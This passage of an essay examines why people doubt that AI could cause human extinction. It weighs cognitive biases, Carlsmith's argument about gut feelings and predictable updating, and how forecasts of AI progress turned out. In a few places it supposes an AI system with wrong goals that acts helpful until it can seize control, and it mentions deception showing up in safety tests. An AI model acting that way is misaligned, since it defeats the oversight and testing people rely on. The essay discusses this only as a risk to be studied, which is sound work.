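People's optimism about their own prospects doesn't explain why someone would doubt that AI could cause human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so nobody can think themselves less at risk from it than the average person. The bias is also weaker for events outside a person's control, according to a review cited in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, and few people have any control over what AI companies build. People can also be optimistic about themselves but pessimistic about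 everyone else. *The bright side of pessimism*, a study of Italians, measures personal optimism and pessimism about the nation separately. If people are optimistic only about themselves, they have no reason to dismiss a shared catastrophe, whether from AI or nuclear war.

The bias better explains the developers Critch had in mind. A company might admit that advanced AI is dangerous but think that accidents will happen only to its less careful competitors. If five companies each believe their own system is the safest, at least four are wrong, and all five would probably believe it however dangerous the systems were.

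### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps multiplying by the same factor, for example by doubling every week. People tend to imagine such growth as a straight line, and this exponential growth bias is much better established than optimism bias. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that it affects even people with advanced training in mathematics. In the study that *Intuition and exponential growth* reports, people estimated how far a disease would spread. Some of them learned the daily growth rate, while others learned how long the number of cases took to double:

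| What people learned | Correct answer | Median answer | Share showing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases grow by 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth was worse for faster growth, but hearing about doubling times made it less common. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people still badly underestimated exponential growth during the COVID-19 epidemic, when they were very aware of it. They came close to the right answer when they saw the data on a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

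In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner looked for exponential growth bias in people's beliefs about AI. They ran two experiments with several hundred Americans and concluded that the bias leads people to underestimate what AI can do. A University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, quotes Meikle's illustration of a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. It puts the value of the penny at more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

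Unlike optimism bias, this bias could make someone dismiss AI while still fearing nuclear war or an asteroid, because neither of those dangers depends on a technology that improves faster and faster. But it should also make people underrate pandemics, and more people picked a pandemic than AI in YouGov's poll. Recent experience of a pandemic may have offset the bias.

The bias also doesn't fully account for YouGov's finding that the public expects AI to improve very little in the next ten years, because even someone who drew a straight line through the past few years of progress would expect much more.

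Someone with exponential growth bias, who pictures all growth as a straight line, will expect modest progress whether AI improves steadily or doubles its abilities every few months, so her forecast is little evidence of which will happen. The bias is a reason to discount her doubts that AI will soon become far more capable than people, but not any belief she has that developers will be able to control a very capable system. It is also no reason to discount the forecast of an engineer who has studied the growth curves and has a specific reason to expect them to flatten.

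### Availability and science fiction

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up compared such errors with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. People may have made these errors because they more easily remembered the deaths they had read about, or because they assumed that newspapers report causes of death in proportion to how common they are.

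Yudkowsky suggests that people may not take human extinction seriously because nobody remembers one. People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, and one researcher concluded that they treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. If people doubt the danger of extinction for the same reason, their doubt isn't evidence about how likely extinction is, because no living person could remember one however likely it was.

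The fact that nobody remembers an AI catastrophe doesn't explain why people take nuclear war more seriously than AI, since no nuclear war has ended humanity either. A debunker could reply that people have seen photographs of Hiroshima, but nothing similar that helps them picture an AI catastrophe.

People have seen AI catastrophes in films, and writers disagree about how this affects their view of the risk. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and thinks that people treat invented events as precedents. If so, the films should make an AI catastrophe seem more likely. PauseAI thinks they make it seem less likely, because the hero usually outsmarts the machine and viewers come to expect a happy ending. Other writers think the films make the subject look silly. One former doubter recalls finding the arguments for the danger convincing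 but being put off by how the conclusion sounded.

These explanations are too flexible as they stand. One is that people doubt the danger because they have no mental picture of the catastrophe, and another is that they doubt it because they have a vivid picture from films. Together they would fit almost any doubter. Very few people in YouGov's poll picked zombies, which are easy to picture, so a vivid image is not enough to make people believe in a threat. Perhaps people know that zombies are fiction and mistakenly put AI in the same category. That could explain why they single out AI, but such a mistake would not be an effect of availability, and the claim that people make it would need its own evidence.

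### Scope insensitivity

In one experiment, researchers asked people how large a tax increase they would accept to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 birds. This is an example of scope insensitivity, the failure to care much more about a problem when it is much larger. It also affects judgements about human lives, though not always as strongly. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk of death and $15.23 to remove a risk 600 times as large.

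Kahneman and others suggest that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how bad this makes them feel. Alternatively, people may give enough to feel generous, or they may have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment" and offer it whenever they are asked about the subject.

PauseAI argues that people should treat a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people as equivalent to the certain death of 80 million, and that scope insensitivity keeps them from doing so. Yudkowsky thinks that considering extinction may even put people in a different frame of mind. He offers only the personal observation that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to it by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

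The bird experiment measured only how much people would pay to save birds they believed were dying. Scope insensitivity is therefore a poor explanation of why someone thinks AI is safe. Critch does apply it to estimates of risk, but says it could make them too high as well as too low.

Scope insensitivity is more plausible as an explanation of why some people say they accept the AI risk claim but give it no weight, as many voters in The Argument's poll seemed to do. If the bias is responsible, people who expect a nuclear war to end humanity should be just as reluctant to make preventing one a priority, which a pollster could easily check. The bias also gives such people a reason to distrust their own calm. If someone would feel much the same about a thousand deaths as about eight billion, her not being very upset is no sign that little is at stake.

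### Self-interest

People tend to judge evidence more harshly when they dislike the conclusion it supports. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, they ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a welcome conclusion, but whether it compels them to believe an unwelcome one. In experiments by Taber and Lodge, students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and put more effort into attacking the ones they disagreed with. Students who knew the most about politics were more prone to this, presumably because they could think of more objections.

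Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, thinks that people whose income, reputation and shares depend on AI are similarly biased towards dismissing its risks. Yampolskiy compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Pride could have the same effect as money. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, was slow to take the warnings seriously, and told an interviewer that it is hard to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous. PauseAI quotes Bengio as saying, "I didn't want to think too much about it."

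If self-interest shapes opinions about AI, people who work on it should be less worried than the public, and they seem to be. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 authors of AI publications in 2024, and the authors were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared 119 AI experts with 1,100 members of the public and found that the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits.

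But experts also know more about AI, and people who already like a technology are more likely to choose a career in it. Yudkowsky's chapter includes another possible explanation. When Finucane and colleagues gave people information that lowered their estimate of the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, those people also came to think it was riskier, although the information had no bearing on its risks. Experts who are impressed by AI's benefits might therefore underrate its risks even if they had no money invested in it. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare AI experts who own shares in AI companies with equally knowledgeable experts who don't.

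Self-interest has not made most AI researchers deny the danger, judging by the estimates they gave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They might have given higher estimates if their careers did not depend on AI, but many evidently accept something close to the AI risk claim.

Meikle and Bonner suggest a motive that could affect even people with no career in AI to protect, which is wanting humans to remain superior to machines. In their experiments, people rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate themselves. This may be wishful thinking, but someone can also expect computers to improve quickly and doubt that people will suffer for it without contradicting themselves. Fear might also lead people to avoid the subject, although nuclear war is frightening too, and most people still seem to believe in that risk.

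Self-interest is a good reason to discount reassurance from someone who does have a lot to lose. An executive with a fortune in AI shares would want to call AI safe whether or not it was, so her saying so is weak evidence. Her saying that AI is dangerous would be much stronger evidence, unless her company benefits from talk of danger, as some critics believe. But her motives affect only how far people should trust her word. If she also explains how her company would shut down a system that misbehaved, people can assess that plan without knowing what she owns.

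### The reply that the arguments are weak

Many doubters would say that none of these biases explains their view. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) tried to explain why even people who work on AI safety had resisted the author's argument that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity. In an earlier essay, the same author, writing as A. Nobody, had claimed that no one had found a flaw in the argument and that people rejected it because it conflicted with their worldview. One commenter replied that people rejected the argument because they didn't think it was very good. The commenter added that physicists accepted the strange claims of quantum physics, which the author had brought up, because experiments supported them.

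This reply is also a claim about psychology, but in this case it seems more likely than the author's. People who work on AI safety already take the possibility of extinction seriously, so a general reluctance to think about it would not explain why they disliked one particular essay. The author's reasoning is an example of what Ballantyne calls dogmatic dismissal, because the author assumes that the argument is sound.

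The reply proves less about doubters in general. Motivated scepticism works by making unwelcome arguments look weak, so a biased reader would sincerely report that the arguments were bad. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, so other doubters may not have heard the arguments. Some may have understood the arguments and found real faults in them.

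The way doubters argue gives little sign of bias either. Koçak and colleagues compared guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast and found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, including forecasts and values, when discussing the same topic. The pessimists' arguments were slightly longer, averaging 5.85 premises to the optimists' 5.47. This doesn't rule out bias, since a biased person can construct a normal-looking argument, but it means a debunker can't use the form of the doubters' arguments as evidence of bias.

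Yudkowsky warns against using the chapter's biases as accusations. Someone who has learned a long list of errors can always find one that seems to match an uncomfortable truth, and use it as a reason to reject that truth. He advises finding the factual mistakes in a person's view before discussing her psychology, much as C. S. Lewis recommended.

### How to test one of the explanations

No published study seems to have measured any of these five biases and belief in an AI catastrophe in the same people. Meikle and Bonner came closest, but asked about AI's abilities and their implications, not about extinction. Guingrich and Graziano, whose study PsyPost describes, found that lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, but these are personality traits, not biases. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) measured "AI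 pessimism aversion" and found it more or less unrelated to risk aversion, contrary to its prediction that people who dislike risk would show less of it. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk and thought there should be.

Exponential growth bias would be a good place to start, because researchers can measure it without mentioning AI and can also reduce it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* provides a model. In its first study, people guessed how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020, and they underestimated the growth by 46% on average. As the title states, correcting the mistake made people more willing to support social distancing. An experiment on AI could work as follows:

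1. Ask a large sample of adults how savings and bacteria grow, to measure their bias. Then ask how likely they think it is that AI, nuclear war or an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century.
2. Teach half of them, chosen at random, how exponential growth works, without mentioning AI. Give the others an equally long lesson on an unrelated topic.
3. Describe an imaginary AI system and how long a task it can complete. Half of each group reads that this has doubled every six months, from 1 hour to 2 and then 4. The other half reads that it has grown by an hour every six months, from 1 hour to 2 and then 3.
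4. Say that the trend will continue, and ask everyone how long a task the system will complete three years after the first figure, and how likely it is to escape human control.
5. Repeat the questions about real AI, nuclear war and asteroids.

The correct predictions are 64 hours for the doubling system and 7 hours for the other. Someone who kept adding the last increase in the doubling series would predict only 12 hours. If the bias causes people's doubts, those who had the unrelated lesson should give fairly similar predictions for the two systems and consider them about equally safe, so their lack of worry would be insensitive to how fast the system was improving. Those who learned about exponential growth should worry more about the doubling system but not about the other one. They should also become more worried about real AI, but no more worried about nuclear war or asteroids.

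Other results would count against the explanation. If the lesson on growth made people more worried about both systems, it might just have made them anxious, or led them to guess what the researchers wanted. If people correctly predicted 64 hours but still thought the system was safe, exponential growth bias might explain why people underestimate AI's abilities but not why they doubt that it will be catastrophic. The researchers would then have to ask participants for their reasons. They would also have to repeat the experiment with AI researchers before applying the results to that group, since AI researchers may have formed their views by studying the trends rather than guessing how a curve will continue.

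## Gut disbelief and predictable changes of mind

Even people who have studied the trends in AI can feel that nothing terrible will happen. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes having this feeling for years. When someone first told him about the danger in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments, took them seriously and worked on the subject, but still didn't feel worried. Nuclear war made him think of burning cities, while AI made him think of tiny robots that he couldn't really picture. He once asked someone at a research institute how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and was told "whirling knives."

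At the time, Carlsmith took his calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. In his essay, he explains why he now gives that calm less weight. The essay is the most careful attempt to explain away gut disbelief in an AI catastrophe, and because he examines his own feelings, he doesn't have to accuse anyone else of bias.

### The case against trusting a calm gut

The argument runs roughly as follows:

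1. Gut feelings respond mainly to what is vivid and near.
2. They have therefore misled people about things those people already knew, such as that war is horrible and that they will die.
3. New AI systems surprised Carlsmith at a gut level even though his explicit beliefs had predicted them.
4. An AI catastrophe is neither vivid nor near, so he would probably feel calm whether or not one was coming.
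5. Therefore, his calm is only weak evidence that there is no danger.

In the war example, young men enlist eagerly and come home horrified. Some of them had false beliefs about war. Others would have said beforehand that the trenches would be terrible and that some of their friends would die, but didn't feel it until they got there. Similarly, everyone knows that they will die, yet a patient who hears that she has months to live often feels that she has learned something new. Carlsmith concludes that a gut feeling that you won't die is not much evidence that you won't.

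Carlsmith's own surprises were milder. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the new ones in 2023, part of him was still astonished that they were real. That April, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated world and held a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. A year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see something like this one day, so the picture should hardly have affected him.

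The first premise is the least secure, because it is about what causes a feeling, and people are poor judges of that. The third is better supported, because Carlsmith knows what he had predicted and how he reacted, so he can tell that his feelings lagged behind his beliefs even if he doesn't know why.

How much feeling calm should lower your credence in a catastrophe depends on how likely you would be to feel calm if one were coming. Suppose your credence is 10% before you consider your feelings, and you would feel calm with probability 0.98 if you were safe. If you would feel calm with probability 0.95 even if a catastrophe were coming, your calm should lower your credence only to about 9.7%. If that probability were 0.5, your credence should fall to about 5.4%. The examples of war and death suggest that 0.95 is more realistic. But Carlsmith chose them because we already know that the gut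 was wrong, so they can't show how often it is wrong when an alarming argument leaves people unmoved.

### When to listen to the gut

Carlsmith thinks gut feelings are sometimes wiser than explicit reasoning, so he doesn't recommend ignoring them. In his view, someone who says she believes something but neither feels nor acts as if it were true should stop and wonder why. He also warns that people who urge you to ignore your gut may be trying, intentionally or not, to get past important defences. He asks readers to be especially wary when he himself questions their gut feelings.

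This caution is sensible. Suppose a salesman offers a saver a guaranteed return of 20% a year, and she can't find a mistake in his figures but feels that something is wrong. Even if he told her that gut feelings about abstract financial products are unreliable, she should keep her money. Her unease probably comes from long experience of people who want something from her. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so the feeling that it will be harmless can't have the same support. It might, however, draw on experience of alarming arguments in general.

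Trying to feel a danger more strongly can also do harm. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a reply to Carlsmith by a student who came to feel what they had previously only believed about AI. The student examined those beliefs more closely as a result, but also became depressed, lost motivation and thought less clearly. Carlsmith answered that how to live with a belief is a separate question from whether the feeling is good evidence. The student's experience suggests that the two questions are partly connected, since fear can make people reason worse.

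### A limit on expected changes of mind

Carlsmith noticed that whenever a much better AI system came out, many people who had not been worried about AI became worried. This makes sense if the system was better than they expected, but if they had expected it to be about that good, they learned very little from its release and should have been worried already.

Your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that any chance of evidence for a claim has to be balanced by a chance of evidence against it. You can still predict which way your credence will probably move. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to read the result, you will very probably become more confident, but only by one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that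 your credence will fall by 99 points.

The principle also limits how likely you can think a large rise is. Let p be your credence now and q the chance that it will ever reach k times p. Imagine writing down your credence the first time it reaches that level or, if it never does, when you finally learn the truth. The average of what you might write down has to be p. With probability q you write down at least kp, and otherwise you write down at least 0. So:

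p ≥ q × kp + (1 − q) × 0

q ≤ 1/k

You should therefore think there is at most a 1/k chance that your credence will ever reach k times its present level. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) proves the same result for forecasts of who will win a sports match. If a team starts with a 20% chance of winning, a coherent forecast of its chances will reach 80% in at most a quarter of such matches.

Someone with a 1% credence in an AI catastrophe should think there is at most a 10% chance that her credence will ever reach 10%. The limit is much lower for people who are more confident that AI is safe. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, though he has since called this too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense. The table also includes the sceptics from the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported. Their median credence was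 0.12%, and the table shows how likely they should have thought they were to ever reach the concerned group's 20%.

| Credence now | Higher credence | Greatest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | 20% | 0.6% |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | 1% | 0.002% |

The same rule applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance, so she should think it at most 1% likely that she will ever give survival a 1% chance. However, the rule doesn't limit how likely a low credence is to fall. Someone with a credence of 10% could coherently expect a 60% chance of dropping to 5%, as long as she also expected a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%.

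Some common attitudes break the rule. Suppose a sceptic says that the risk is below one in a thousand and that she will take it seriously when a leading scientific journal does. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and this would raise her credence above 1%, her credence should already be above one in a thousand.

Carlsmith thinks gut feelings lead people into this mistake because they can't feel now how frightened they will be later. In his example, you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be frighteningly clever. Before seeing it, you put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if you would raise the 20% to 50% on meeting such a system, your overall estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

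He made a similar mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. This implied a risk of about 8% if they did build it. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such an increase was less than 50% likely. He may have received new evidence since then, but he suspects that his first number was too low.

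### What the limit cannot do

The rule describes a perfectly consistent reasoner, but people usually have no exact credences for it to apply to. Carlsmith imagines asking someone how likely it is that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. The estimate has risen by a factor of ten billion, but this shows only that the person was making numbers up.

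People's worry about AI also changes with their mood, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. Suppose your credence in catastrophe goes from 20% to 30% and back again ten times. Each rise should have a chance of at most 2/3. Each fall is a rise in the chance of survival from 70% to 80%, so it should have a chance of at most 7/8. The chance of ten such swings is then at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%. Anyone who expects to swing like this every month isn't treating each day's feeling as a considered credence. Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different parts seem important on different days.

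The rule also doesn't give anyone a reason to stick to an old estimate. If someone with Thorstad's number came to think the risk was 20%, the rule implies that, by her earlier standards, this change had less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. She should not settle on a lower figure just to seem consistent. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting whatever estimate now seems right.

### When growing worry is reasonable

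Someone can reasonably expect to become more worried even if she thinks AI will probably turn out to be safe. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to people building advanced AI and a 10% risk of catastrophe if they do, with no risk otherwise. Her credence in catastrophe is 5%. It should rise to 10% if advanced AI arrives and fall to zero if it never does. She therefore has a 50% chance of doubling her credence, which is the most the rule allows.

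Carlsmith gives a similar example from Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign telling you so after one mile. Your risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% after a mile, when you see no sign, even though you will probably survive.

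Survey answers from AI experts have the same structure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progressed rapidly. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' overall estimate for 2050 at 2%. These are group medians, but an individual expert with the same numbers should raise her estimate from 2% to 5% if progress turns out to be rapid. Rapid progress alone would not justify a jump to 30%.

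The exception also depends on when the evidence arrives. If the people in the boat could hear from far away how big the waterfall was, their worry would not have to rise before it fell. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving seems to expect little such warning. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 50% and argues that the answers will come too late. If they do, worry could keep growing without anyone learning whether it was justified.

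Pessimists can abuse this reasoning by counting every bad sign in their favour and treating good signs as irrelevant. Carlsmith recalls someone saying that he would accept empirical evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This is inconsistent, because if signs of deception in AI systems should make people more worried, their absence in a good test should make them less worried, even if only slightly.

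### Whether fear up close deserves more trust

Carlsmith raised his estimate partly because he expected to be frightened when he met a very capable AI. But fear can be mistaken too, as in his example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate in advance, because being on the plane will make her more afraid without giving her any evidence about its safety.

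Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, and usually trusts his future self because he will know more by then. He would trust a soldier over a journalist to know what a casualty means, even if the journalist has the correct number. This is fair when people can learn something by being close. But the soldier's experience makes him a better judge of how bad a death is, not of how many people will die. Similarly, meeting a powerful AI might teach someone how terrible it would be to lose control of it without making her better at estimating the probability. If we give less weight to people's calm because it comes from being far from the danger, we should also give less weight to their fear to the extent that it comes from being close.

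A related objection is that Carlsmith's surprises were about what AI could do, and a person can underestimate what a technology can do without underestimating its dangers. Someone who knows that a 400-tonne aircraft can fly may still be amazed to see one take off, but her amazement gives her no reason to doubt that it is safe. Carlsmith's surprise in 2023 was a good reason to distrust any feeling that powerful AI would never arrive, but a much weaker reason to distrust a feeling that people would be able to control it.

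Getting to know AI systems could also make people too calm. SmarterArticles describes someone who reads a researcher's warning of extinction and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to summarise a document. In the Yahoo survey, 53% of Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Carlsmith has noticed that people can react surprisingly little when AI does something they once expected to find frightening. They are in the same apartment, wearing the same socks, so it doesn't feel like the disaster they had imagined.

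Using a helpful chatbot is good evidence about that chatbot but weaker evidence about a later system that could take control, especially if a system with the wrong goals would behave just as helpfully until it could do so. This is a problem for Carlsmith, who says that if he finds advanced AI less frightening than he expected, he will take this as a sign that he was too worried before. By then he might just have got used to it. He could reasonably be reassured if the system had passed safety tests that a dangerous one would probably have failed, but not if he had only had a year of pleasant conversations with it.

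### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Carlsmith predicted in his essay that AI would get much better, and said that people should already take this into account. Forecasters generally expected too little progress. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters kept making the same mistake.

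A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the progress that AI went on to make:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
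| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unexpected improvement in language models could have caused all four mistakes, so they are not independent. The forecasters also expected too much progress in making clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't biased against new technology in general. Across all the questions with known answers, predicting no change beat the typical individual forecaster. Assuming the world will stay much the same may therefore be a good habit that happened to fail for AI.

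Forecasters kept underestimating AI after that. In October 2026, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

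Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but his forecast was still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

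Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd points out that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

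Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes in those early forecasts. One was failing to see that on this kind of steadily rising curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. This mistake resembles the tendency to imagine exponential growth as a straight line. The other was uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last. That doubt was reasonable at the time, so we don't need a bias to explain it.

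People have since raised their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Since they had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. A single surprise could have moved everyone in the same direction, so this doesn't prove that they should have predicted the change. But they were still too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

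### What the record shows about feelings of safety

The record is a good reason to distrust a feeling that AI will not become very capable soon. How much it should raise someone's credence in catastrophe depends on why she thought catastrophe unlikely. Suppose she gave a 20% chance to superhuman AI by 2040 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it came, for an overall risk of 1%. If she raises the first number to 60% because of the record, her overall estimate should rise to 3%, since the record is not evidence about whether 5% was too low.

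People who underestimate AI's progress are not always calm about its effects. Superforecasters and the public both underestimated it, but 70% of superforecasters on the same panel thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy about the near future had almost no correlation with how high they thought the long-term risks were, so we can't use their accuracy on benchmark scores to decide whose sense of danger to trust.

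Being good at predicting AI's abilities may not help much with predicting what people will do about them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly came true, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on both its abilities and how people respond, since governments and companies could slow down or add safeguards.

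Nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of catastrophe itself. Even someone who gave extinction a 20% chance by 2100 would have expected to be alive in 2026, so people's survival until now is only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Some experts who already took the danger seriously have become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If he had only become more confident that very powerful AI would arrive soon, his worry could have grown in the way the waterfall example allows. If he had also seen signs that people could not control it, those signs would be evidence about the danger itself, and others could examine them without trusting his gut or their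 own.

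## The case that disbelief in AI catastrophe is reasonable

People have heard many predictions of catastrophe, and most have failed. If this is why someone disbelieves the AI risk claim, explaining her disbelief does not discredit it, because the explanation includes a good reason for it. Her disbelief may be insensitive, meaning that she would still hold it if the claim were true. But the belief that all emeralds are green is also insensitive in this sense, and it is still reasonable.

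However, she has learned from experience only that predictions of this kind usually fail. She would find a true prediction as hard to believe as a false one. She can therefore use the failed predictions to estimate how likely the claim is before considering the arguments, but she should not then count her feeling that it is absurd as further evidence.

### "It is ridiculous" as an argument

People who call an AI catastrophe ridiculous may have several arguments in mind without separating them. One is that humanity's output has grown for about 12,000 years despite plagues, wars and famines, and extinction would end that very long trend. Few people have studied the figures, but most have a sense that civilisation keeps growing.

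The figures are less reassuring than that sense. Total output has grown faster and faster, and one curve fitted to it reaches infinity in 2047. Growth can't continue like that, so the curve can't forecast later years. If anything, it suggests that something unusual will happen soon. Output could also keep rising even if machines replaced the people who consume it.

Another argument is that clever theories about the future are often wrong. Marxists, for example, had detailed reasons for expecting capitalism to collapse. Someone who fears AI may reply that even if her theory is wrong, AI could still be dangerous in a way she hasn't thought of. A sceptic can answer that without the theory, the only evidence is the record so far, in which AI has mostly become more useful.

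People also distrust the idea of AI catastrophe because they know it from science fiction. This can be reasonable even if writers choose their plots without regard to what is likely. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about future technology, of which 100 are right, and that a tenth of the right ideas and a tenth of the wrong ones make good films. People hear about an idea if it is right, because experts discuss it, or if it makes a good film. They will hear about all 100 right ideas, ten of which are also in films, and about 90 wrong ones, all from films. An idea they have seen in a film therefore has only a 10% chance of being right, while one they have heard about only from experts is certain to be right.

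But 10% was the chance that any of the 1,000 ideas was right to begin with. The film explains why people have heard of the idea, so they can't take its fame as a sign that it is right, but the film isn't evidence against the idea either. This explanation matters much less once researchers discuss an idea for reasons of their own, as they now do with AI.

Finally, someone who persuades others that AI will kill them can gain status and donations whether or not it will. This incentive, like an executive's ownership of AI shares, affects only how far to trust that person's word.

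### Krueger's heuristics

Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which ones deserve attention. The AI researcher David Krueger listed eight heuristics that would lead a busy machine learning researcher to ignore warnings of an AI takeover:

1. The people who are worried are outsiders, not experts.
2. Every new technology has had its prophets of doom, and the world got better.
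3. Nobody can explain concretely how it would happen.
4. The idea comes straight out of science fiction.
5. Nobody can test it.
6. It is too extreme.
7. It doesn't match the researcher's own experience of AI systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
8. It is too far off for anyone to prepare for.

Krueger thinks that such heuristics are generally accurate, but that people who apply them to AI often misunderstand what the worried researchers believe. Some commenters complained that the list made the sceptics' reasons look sillier than they are. One offered a better version of the fifth heuristic, which is that researchers do their best work when they can quickly find out whether they are right, and they can't do this with a problem that people get only one chance to solve. The commenter had avoided the field for years because of this, but it is not a reason to doubt that the problem is real.

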